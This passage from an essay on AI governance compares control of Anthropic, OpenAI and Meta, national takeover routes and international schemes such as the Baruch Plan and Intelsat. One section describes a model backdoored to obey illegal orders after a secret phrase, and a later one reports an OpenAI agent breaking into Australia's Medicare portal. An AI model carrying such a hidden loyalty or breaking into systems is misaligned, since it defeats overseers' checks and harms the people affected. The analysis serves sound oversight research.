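Critics have also long suspected that shareholders could override the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), lawyers who worked on the trust's design described a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change it. The required majority grows over time. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critic pointed out that stockholders can do this without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement in early October 2026. Fried thinks the failsafe makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them won't go too far.

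The listing has probably changed who could overrule the trust. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes, and public shareholders together never have more than 49.9% of the votes. Employees have their own share class, which votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support. If he is right, the trust can restrain a chief executive who has lost the support of either his co-founders or his staff, but not one who has the support of both.

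Meta has no trust or foundation. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds super-voting shares that give him more than half the votes, so he can elect the whole board that supervises him. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions his shares as a precedent for Anthropic's plan.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
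| Who elects the directors? | The Foundation | The trust (four) and the founders (three) | Zuckerberg |
| Who could dismiss the chief executive? | The board, which the Foundation can replace | The board, where the trust's directors have a majority if every seat is filled | Nobody, against his will |
| Who can stop a release? | Altman or the Foundation's safety committee | The prospectus leaves this unclear | Zuckerberg |
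| Who can change the arrangement? | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | Probably the founders and employees together | Zuckerberg |

Anthropic's column has a gap because Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. OpenAI confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing in June without settling on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In July it added the heads of two banks to its boards, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) mentions 2027 as a possible year for the listing.

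Selling shares to the public normally gives outsiders some power, but Anthropic has warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules do not require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on it. Even after the founders' share lapses, an investor could not quickly take over the board seats open to shareholders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms.

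The listing does make the company easier to scrutinize. A listed company has to publish its accounts and describe its risks, and employees who report wrongdoing get more legal protection. Bostrom counts these duties, along with lawsuits and activist investors, among the reasons AI companies stayed private for so long. Anyone can now look up the rules of Anthropic's F share, while Aprill says it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed because it doesn't have to publish much. But a prospectus doesn't show what a company's best internal model can do this month, or whose orders it follows.

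A share price can also weaken the employees and directors who are supposed to say no to a company's leaders, because those who own shares lose money if halting a release lowers the price. Fried thinks that if investors dislike OpenAI's structure, the company may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

### Bostrom's case for open global investment

Bostrom wants to use shareholding to spread control and profit around the world. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI, people and governments everywhere can buy shares, and the host country regulates the companies but promises not to take them over. He thinks the situation in 2025 already roughly matched this model, so he is partly trying to persuade governments not to move away from it.

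Bostrom's fullest example is a single US company, "AGI Corp". It sells shares to individuals, investment funds, charities and foreign governments, including strategic rivals, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. There are three classes of share, all with a claim on the profits. Anyone can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes and Class C shares a thousand, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may own either class. Founders and other key parties could receive the Class C shares. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be spread widely. But with these numbers, if one share in every thousand were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have just over half the votes.

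The host government could ban products it considers unsafe, halt work on stronger models until the company meets safety standards, vet technical staff and require protection against spies. Other countries would make their own rules for AI used on their territory. The host would give up the power to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

Since a government could break such a promise, Bostrom suggests ways to discourage this. The company could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad. It could also give several countries shared control of an off-switch. Each country would regularly send a message signed with its own key, and the data centres would run only while enough messages kept arriving. With 12 countries and a minimum of five messages, at least eight countries would have to stay silent to shut the data centres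 down.

He has several reasons for preferring this to nationalisation. Property law is old and well tested, and wealthy and powerful people who own shares would defend it. If a company and a government must both approve a dangerous step, there are two chances to stop it, while a government project offers only one. Such a project might also escape democratic control. Harry Truman, as vice president, knew nothing of the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died. Rivals who can buy into the company also have a little less reason to race or sabotage it.

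Bostrom also argues that nationalisation would be less fair than share ownership, because a project owned by the United States would shut out 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96.

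This works for profits, but not for votes. At Anthropic, seven people control 50.1% of the general votes. If the other 49.9% were spread as unequally as the world's shares are, the Gini coefficient for votes would be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.95, or 0.96 using Bostrom's higher figure. By his measure, votes in a listed company with a founders' share are about as unequal as in a nationalised project. But Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders, whereas Americans could vote out the leaders of a nationalised project if it stayed democratic.

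Some critics object that the model would give an immense fortune, and extra influence over the future, to founders and early investors whom they blame for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that these people invested under the rules of the time and that society should be reluctant to take their gains afterwards. People who disapprove of what they did can withhold praise. Governments could also add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on gains above a trillion dollars, and still respect the model as long as the rates stay well below 100%. This is a fair answer about money, but taxes wouldn't reduce the owners' voting power. The owners might also argue that a tax only they would ever pay breaks the host's promise not to impose punitive taxes.

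Another objection is that shareholding follows wealth. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and a person in a poor country would have next to no say. Bostrom concedes this but replies that the same person would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, a US government project or a private company. Sovereign wealth funds, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and taxes on the profits would reach many who own none. But at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, a fund would have to pay $15 billion for 1% of the company, and would get less than 1% of the votes. Bostrom's reply therefore shows that poor people might do better than under nationalisation, but not that they would have a say.

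Open global investment does little about the danger Cotra describes. Bostrom intends it for the years before superintelligence and admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a very fast intelligence explosion. In that case he would involve the government more closely, through regular meetings, officials inside the company or a public-private partnership. He takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. But in the version with one, governments would help it build the kind of big lead Cotra fears by holding back its competitors.

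### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra is more interested in two rules than in keeping several companies at the same level, because a tighter race would leave less time to make AI safe and nobody could keep the companies level precisely. The first rule would require a company to offer any model it uses internally for sale to anyone. The second would require it to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently.

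The first rule would stop a company from keeping its best AI to itself. Rivals, auditors and the army could buy the same model, so the company could not secretly be years ahead of them. The rule might also make companies more careful, because a model would have to be fit for outside customers before employees could use it.

Equal access to a model does not make its users equal, however. A company with a million chips can run far more copies than its customers can, and it can set prices high enough to keep that advantage. The rule also conflicts with national security. Bostrom expects that the US government may restrict sales of the most capable AI to foreigners and even to its own citizens, and some models will be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Selling only to the government, licensed auditors and rival developers would avoid much of this problem, though someone would have to decide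 who qualifies. And if rivals can use a leader's best model for their own research, they will catch up faster, which brings back the tight race that Cotra wanted to avoid.

To check compliance, an inspector could compare digital fingerprints of the models running on the company's own servers with those of the models on sale, and then account for how the company's chips are used. The accounting would have to be nearly complete. If inspectors could explain 99% of the use of a million chips, the remaining 1% would be enough to run a hidden model on 10,000 chips around the clock. A company could also describe a model's work as part of a training run or a test, so the rule would need to cover any model that does useful work, not only finished products.

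The second rule deals with the other danger, a government that depends on AI with a private loyalty. A model that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces employees who might have refused. But laws differ between countries, and courts and presidents disagree about what they mean. A company rich enough to influence legislators can also get them changed. And because it is generally legal to become overwhelmingly rich, a law-abiding AI could still help a company become dominant through ordinary business.

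This rule is also much harder to verify. Testers can give a model illegal orders that seem to come from the chief executive and see whether it refuses. But someone might have trained it to obey such orders only after it receives a secret phrase. If the phrase is ten random words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possibilities, too many for testers to find it by guessing. So inspectors would have to watch the training. They would need to see the data and instructions, records of every training run, which no single person can alter, and proof that the model in use came from the recorded runs. Even then, a model can turn out differently from what its trainers intended. Cotra thinks training could give AI systems reasons to undermine human control even if nobody wanted that.

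I expect the first rule to come sooner, because counting chips is easier than finding out whom a model is loyal to. But the second rule matters more once the state relies on a single company's AI.

Both rules need a third party to check them, as Cotra says, and the present candidates are not very convincing. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a foundation, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trust gets advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but has no management power. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which would help if they could see training runs and publish what they found. Only a government could force every company to admit inspectors, and it might go further than inspection. One reader who commented on Cotra's essay thinks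 it much more likely that the state will partly or fully nationalise the companies, with the executive branch heavily involved in deciding what the most advanced AI is trained to want.

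## Control by a national government

Strictly speaking, nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of a company. A government can also direct advanced AI while private investors still own it, and the United States tried several ways of doing this in 2026. Each gives some official a decision that a chief executive used to make, while Congress and the courts keep some power to block it.

### Ways for a state to take control

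| Route | Who gains which decision | What Congress can refuse | What the courts can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The official who votes the state's shares picks the directors | The money to buy the shares | A seizure without fair payment |
| A single state project | The project's director decides what to train, the president what to use it for | The money, and a law against rival projects | Little, if the work is secret and nobody outside can sue |
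| Compulsory orders | The president decides whose needs a company must serve first | Renewal of the law behind the orders | Orders that go beyond that law |
| Contracts | The department that buys the AI decides which terms it will accept | The budget | Punishment of a company for saying no |
| Licensing | An agency decides which models may go on sale | The law that creates the licence | Decisions with no basis in that law |

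A small stake in a company can be enough to give a government control if it carries special rights. The Trump administration used its stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, as Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 Trump said his administration was also exploring stakes in the major AI companies, according to TOTM's *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table*.

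In a single national project, the government would pool the country's best researchers and chips and train the most advanced models itself. Congress could refuse to fund it, but that check is weak when the work is secret. Most members who voted to fund the Manhattan Project did not know what it was for.

Compulsory orders could produce much the same result without a purchase. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders first and control how essential materials and services are distributed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a president might use it to claim most of the country's large data centres for a government project. Private companies would keep their shares, staff and offices but have nothing to train frontier models on. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act allows this, but that it might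 fail in practice without the backing of Congress or the courts. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 1952, when it ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

The United States has no federal licence for AI models, but in 2026 it came close to an informal one. In May the White House was preparing an order under which companies would voluntarily submit models for testing. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, told Trump this would amount to licensing in practice. Newsday reported that Trump cancelled the signing ceremony because he disliked the text, then signed an order in June without a ceremony. In August the White House said it would not publish its framework for vetting models before release, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White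 House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to make it public. While the terms stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether an official has held up a release because the model is dangerous or because someone is displeased with the company that made it.

The armed forces can't veto any of these routes. Officers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, and commanders can decline to rely on a system they don't trust. But they don't decide what the AI learns to do, and the duty to refuse protects people only while humans carry out the orders.

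### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, or compel it under the Defense Production Act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, saying that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

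On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified work. It accepted the "lawful purposes" standard but said its contract contained limits similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a separate version of the label in force. While the case went on, Anthropic could sell to other agencies but not to the Pentagon.

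Both sides had serious arguments. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't choose among lawful military uses, because voters can't remove a supplier. Anthropic argued that the law has not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered but legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Congress could have settled the dispute by writing the limits into law or rejecting them, but it had done neither.

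Anthropic's refusal cost it business but didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI, because a rival was ready to step in. Anthropic was therefore not part of the controlling group. If it had been the only company with good enough AI, its refusal would have mattered much more, and Hegseth would have had a stronger reason to force the company to comply. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for one of them to overpower the state, but easier for the state to ignore one that objects.

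### The case for one national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but its proposal would leave AI companies in private hands. It asked for long-term contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies and priority in the supply of parts. Others have since argued for more direct control.

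One argument for a single national project is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need the government's help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Another argument is that a single project could reduce racing between domestic companies. Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it could keep to one set of limits.

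Another argument for government control is accountability, which matters most to writers on the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with a few oligarchs. He criticizes a draft bill promoted by Anthropic under which, he says, regulators would block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because it was made from the collective work of humanity.

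The arguments from security and accountability conflict. Keeping the weights from foreign spies requires secrecy, but voters can't judge a project they know nothing about.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already taken over AGI development and looks for ways to make that less dangerous. She takes no position on whether a single project would be a good idea. She drew her seven features from interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and matched many of them to existing practice in other risky fields.

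| Feature | What it involves | Model or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, at set increases in computing, and whenever a listed ability appears | CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence |
| Pause protocols | Any technician can halt a training run, and longer halts need approval from higher up | The cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line |
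| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or block major training runs and internal uses | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general for single federal programmes |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rival countries and plans for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
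| Verification project | A national laboratory works out how to check compliance with a future treaty | A joint US-Soviet experiment on nuclear tests in 1988 |
| Automated research plan | The board sets limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how far they speed up the work | No close precedent |

One encouraging precedent is CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The geopolitics division is meant to avoid a mistake of the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. An office that builds AGI has a reason to exaggerate how close the enemy is to building it, so Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the people who make those estimates separate from the builders.

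The board would hold the strongest new power. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or block a model before training, after the main phase of training, before internal use, and before the model gains access to further systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. Approval would require a supermajority. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, that means four votes, so two doubtful members could stop the project.

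The president could also order an immediate halt. Because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks, the order would have to go through one designated person on site, who would also carry out halts that technicians asked for. Anyone checking who controls such a project should find out who holds that job and who can replace them.

Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AI to the wider government. Many people could therefore stop the work, but the president and the officials under him would still decide how to use the result. She says the danger of concentrated power is mostly beyond the scope of her paper, though she wants plans ready in case people inside the project attempt a coup.

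The board's independence would also depend on its members' job security. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is one of her models for the board. Hanson said he was removed without cause. If a president could replace the two doubtful members with willing ones, the supermajority rule would delay him only until the Senate confirmed the replacements.

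The features also fit badly with the commission's goal of getting to AGI first. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that it may become possible to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, so a project that obeyed her rules would probably have to pause. A government that had created the project to beat China would be under strong pressure to change the rules.

### One project or several

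Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the same choice in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and are much less sure that a single project would reduce racing. It would end competition among American developers, but regulation could also restrain them, and competition has some safety benefits, since rivals scrutinise one another's systems. A merger could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose that the United States would reach AGI in 36 months with several projects, and China in 42. Merging the American projects saves six months, which doubles the lead to a year. But if China responds by merging its own projects and saves eight months, the American lead falls to four months. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged American project, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan.

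They find the security argument uncertain as well. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could give strong protection to several companies instead.

They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. Without competition, it would have less reason to sell its best AI widely, so everybody else would be weaker in comparison. It would also work more closely with the White House, because a president can be much more involved in one project than in five. A government could reduce this concentration of power by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But it could later reverse that policy, whereas competing companies have to keep selling to customers to stay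 in business.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good. They had not seen any plan that would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful. The seven features, published nine months later, don't include such a plan because they mainly address accidents and loss of control.

This seems to conflict with *AGI and World Government*, a later paper in which Forethought prefers that a government, rather than a company, build the first AGI. The difference probably arises because the later paper supposes that one project may pull far ahead, while the earlier one compares a world of several AGI projects with a world of one. The case for government leadership over separate projects is stronger if one project is likely to pull far ahead whatever happens than if several can stay roughly level.

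Thierer, in the R Street Institute essay, rejects government control of every kind, including small stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He expects it to stifle innovation, lead companies to seek officials' favor, weaken the United States against its rivals, and give officials power over what AI tells people. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators gradually come to confuse the public interest with that of the companies they regulate. When Kahn took over the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, he decided that the only remedy was to abolish it. Thierer illustrates the danger to speech with the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

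The argument about speech is the hardest to answer, because a government that can order a steel company to keep a plant open could also order an AI company to avoid a subject. The argument about innovation is weaker for AGI than for airlines. Thierer's remedy, competition combined with broad taxes and general regulation, works only while there are competitors. If one company gained a lead of several years, there would be no competitive market left for government control to damage.

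### The September 2026 commitments

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An independent committee of the company's own board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

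A constitution usually gives somebody the power to enforce it. Trump called this one "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company for a bad one. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not name its members.

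How much the accord restrains a company therefore depends on who chooses its directors. Mark Zuckerberg chooses Meta's directors, so he indirectly chooses the committee that will supervise the company's AI. At Anthropic, the committee could include directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The companies have since agreed on dates with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each must have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

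Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as mostly a step in the right direction but finds that it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg called it a start, and the text allows that Congress may eventually turn it into law. Outside auditors could also find things that a company's own staff would rather not report. But the government was much more forceful in February, when it wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits, than in September, when the public wanted limits on the companies. The companies also have some power in this relationship. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

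### China

China's government has the same tools, and far fewer people can refuse it. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering chatbots to the Chinese public, a requirement that works much like a licence. Since 2021 a state-backed fund has owned 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and it holds a seat on the subsidiary's board. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services. The army answers to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands it.

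Formally, the party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, elects the party's leader and could choose another. Recent events suggest that the group whose support Xi needs is much smaller. In October 2025 the party expelled one of the military commission's two vice-chairmen, and in January 2026 the authorities put the other under investigation. If Xi can replace his most senior generals, one of them refusing an order would probably not stop him. Outsiders can't tell whether any group of officials could still stop him by acting together.

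Chinese companies are in an even weaker position. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. He later gave up control of the company. After a similar dispute with the US government, Anthropic sued, won part of its case and listed on the stock market in the same year.

This difference is a reason to want the United States to reach AGI before China, but it can disappear if the United States centralises badly. In an invented example, the United States with several projects has an 80% chance of being first and, if it is, a 5% chance of becoming a dictatorship, so the chance of a democratic winner is 76%. With one project, the chance of being first rises to 90%, but the risk of dictatorship if it wins rises to 20%, so the chance of a democratic winner falls to 72%. In this example,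 centralising makes a democratic winner more likely only if it keeps the risk of dictatorship below about 16%. Hadshar and Davidson describe the same trade-off without numbers and consider it very hard.

### What foreigners can do without a vote

Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and hardly anyone can vote to remove China's leaders. Other countries' options depend on their strength and on whether the power is already dominant. Strong states can act while a project is unfinished. Hastings-Woodhouse expects rivals to try espionage and cyberattacks first, and a nuclear-armed rival might threaten military strikes if it believed the project was about to succeed. She wants the government to have detailed plans for these responses and to find a non-violent way to use its lead that preserves its adversaries' sovereignty. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case she would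 put diplomacy ahead of the race.

Weaker countries mostly depend on others to tell them what is happening. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia is a close American ally, so a country with weaker ties to the United States would be unlikely to get better notice.

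Australia can at least fine a company that does business there, or keep its products out. It would be less able to do either if the US government ran the AI itself, since states are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. Foreigners would also lose some influence inside the laboratories, because many of the researchers are not American citizens and a secret government project would probably exclude most of them.

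The most useful thing a foreign government could ask for in advance is the ability to check promises for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse would put her verification project outside the secret part of the programme, so that scientists from other countries could help develop the methods. Even rivals might take part, as in 1988, when the Soviet Union and the United States tested seismic monitoring together. One approach would build rules into AI chips to block forbidden work. A report she cites estimates that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted effort, so other countries would have to press for it well before anyone is close to dominance.

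## Control by an international institution

Proposals for governments to control AI together come in three designs. An inspectorate checks the companies and governments that build AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear plants. A joint project builds the AI itself on behalf of its member states. A prohibition treaty bans everyone from building it. Only a joint project could become a dominant power, because it alone would own the most capable AI.

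An inspectorate can still be powerful if failing an inspection has consequences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines an International AI Agency with an agreement among the countries that supply advanced chips, under which states could import the chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Whoever can withhold chips belongs to the controlling group of every project that needs new ones. In practice, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the other places whose companies make the chips and chipmaking machines would hold this power, and the agency could only advise them to use it.

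Belfield thinks AI is easier to inspect than nuclear technology in one respect, because its supply chain depends on fewer companies. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He concedes that this argument weakens if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers do without enormous data centres.

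Support for a prohibition is growing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports more than 133,000 signatures on a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that calls for international action against uncontrolled development of superintelligence. A prohibition would need inspectors too, since a country that gives up superintelligence will want proof that its rivals have done the same. It would also need an enforcer strong enough to stop a country that broke the ban.

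### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put atomic energy under an international body. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended an Atomic Development Authority. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it would have owned and controlled all uranium and thorium mining in the world. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, made important changes to the scheme and presented it on 14 June in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

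Baruch's Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch preferred ownership to inspection for two reasons. If only the Authority may run a dangerous plant, then the existence of any other dangerous plant is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what its owners intend. The Authority also had to be the world's leader in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. Both reasons apply to AI. An inspector whose AI is two years behind the developer's will have trouble judging what the developer is doing.

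The Authority's plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world so that no country had them all. Baruch saw the danger that a country could seize an Authority plant on its territory and might then need only 12 months to make a bomb, instead of the several years it would need starting from nothing.

The most disputed part of Baruch's plan was punishment. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could block penalties, including penalties against itself. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

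Within days the Soviet Union proposed a prohibition instead. According to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, Andrei Gromyko's plan would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The two plans differed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and plants to an organisation in which America's friends outnumbered it, give up the power to veto its own punishment, and trust the United States to disarm later. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

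Negotiations over the Baruch Plan had failed by the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would probably have been enough. Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union had been growing since early 1945, and their interests conflicted around the world. By mid-1946, when Baruch was presenting the plan, the American administration had given up any hope it had for international control. Diplomats kept negotiating until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957.

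One failed negotiation can't show that international control is impossible, as Zaidi and Dafoe caution. But AI looks harder to control than nuclear weapons in some ways. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than training runs. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while nobody has found a similar point beyond which better AI stops being useful. A leader in AI would therefore have more reason than the United States had in 1946 to delay giving up its lead.

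### Finding the winning and blocking groups

The dispute over the veto was about who could block a decision. In a body with weighted votes, simple arithmetic is enough to work that out.

Suppose five countries run a joint project and have votes in proportion to what they paid. Country A has 40 votes, B has 20, C and D have 15 each, and E has 10. A winning group is any set of countries with enough votes to pass a decision. A blocking group is any set whose refusal leaves the others with too few votes to pass one.

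| Votes needed (of 100) | Smallest winning group | Smallest blocking group | Can the others outvote A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A and B | A and any one other | Yes, if all four agree |
| 61 | A and any two others | A alone | No |
| 75 | A, B and either C or D | A alone | No |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 61 gives A a veto, because the other four members have exactly 60 votes between them. But A then needs two partners to pass a decision, whereas at 60 it needed only B. At 75, two smaller members, C and D, can also block decisions together, because the remaining three have only 70 votes.

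Alliances among members also change the result. If C, D and E always vote together, they have 40 votes, as many as A, and at a threshold of 61 they can block any decision, just as A can.

Control belongs to whoever decides how the countries in the smallest winning group vote. With a threshold of 60, if A's president and B's prime minister can each tell their delegates how to vote, those two people can pass any decision. If A's delegate needs the approval of A's legislature, the controlling group is much larger.

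### How the American share of Intelsat changed

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, is the closest thing to a successful joint project of this kind. It began in 1964, when the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on expected use of the system, and the United States started with 60.1%. Its share would shrink as new countries joined, but the rules prevented it from falling below 50.5%.

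Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points together, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. The allies together had 39.9 points, so any group of them with more than 27.4 could block a decision. On matters such as budgets and launches, the United States needed only 8.5 extra points after 60 days without agreement. If Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States, the Europeans could only delay those decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

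The United States had control beyond its votes, because the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the whole system. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreements were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later. They got one in the definitive agreements of 1973, which moved management from Comsat to Intelsat over several years and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system.

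The treaty text, reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, also took away the American veto. A substantive decision could pass with the support of at least four governors (the members of Intelsat's board) holding two thirds of the votes. The United States could block this route because the other governors held only 60%. But a decision also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three allies on the board to be sure of blocking a decision.

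This history is encouraging about sharing control, but it is a limited guide to AI. Intelsat's founders could leave the final terms for later because nothing irreversible would happen in the meantime. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance in AI is increasing. Intelsat also never had the power to defeat anyone. Armed forces kept their own classified satellites, and a dissatisfied member could build a rival system, as several regions later did.

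### Forethought's international AGI project

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal adapts the interim Intelsat agreements to an international AGI project and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

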